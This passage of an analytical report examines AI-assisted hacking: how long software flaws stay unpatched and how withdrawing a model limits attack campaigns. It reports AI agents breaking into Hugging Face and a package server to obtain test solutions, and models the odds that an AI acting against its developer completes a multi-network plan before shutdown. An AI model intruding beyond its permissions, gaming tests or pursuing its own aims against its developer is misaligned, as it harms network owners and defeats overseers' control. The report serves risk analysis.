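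Flaws can also remain open long after they are found. In the cases Lbath and colleagues sampled, vendors took a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix in every year from 2016 to 2026. Outside maintainers had fixed the flaws in only 165 of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent them directly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. For 2026, it seems reasonable to assume a much shorter life for flaws that AI tools find easily, and one closer to RAND's figures for the rest.

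### When a developer withdraws the model

A company that runs copies of an AI model on its servers can stop all of them at once. A gang of human hackers can't suffer this kind of shared loss, because if the police arrest one member, the others keep their skills.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of internal models that drove the attack and locked their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped training and running models derived from the main model. The intrusion had already succeeded, but withdrawing the models would have ended any longer plan that depended on them.

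The withdrawal missed another version from the same family, which OpenAI found and shut down on 29 July. The shutdown OpenAI describes also does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that took part. OpenAI kept the withdrawn models' weights in restricted storage and has rules for putting models back into use, so the loss may not be permanent.

A campaign can also continue after the model that started it has stopped. On 19 July, for example, agents running another model from Astra's family regained control of the package server.

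This risk matters most for a system that acts against its developer's wishes and needs several successes. If the chance of getting into each of the five particular networks is 60%, the chance of getting into all five is 8%. That falls to 5% if every attempt, successful or not, has a 10% chance of leading the developer to withdraw the model before the next one, and to 0.5% if the chance of withdrawal is 50%. The July agents incurred this loss to get some test solutions, which is very little to gain from an intrusion.

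None of this applies to copies outside the developer's control. The August campaign against the print-management program ran on a cheap open-weight model, which anybody can download. No company could have switched off the operator's copy, nor could one switch off stolen weights running on a criminal's own machines. The campaign could still have suffered shared losses if defenders had repaired the two flaws or taken down the operator's servers.

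Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models reached the scores of closed models about eight months later. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview.

Withdrawing a closed model therefore keeps its level of skill away from criminals for perhaps four to eight months. If the model was pursuing an aim of its own, withdrawing it could have a much longer effect. Even an equally skilled model from another developer would have no particular reason to continue the same campaign unless somebody directed it to, or it found the first model's notes and acted on them.
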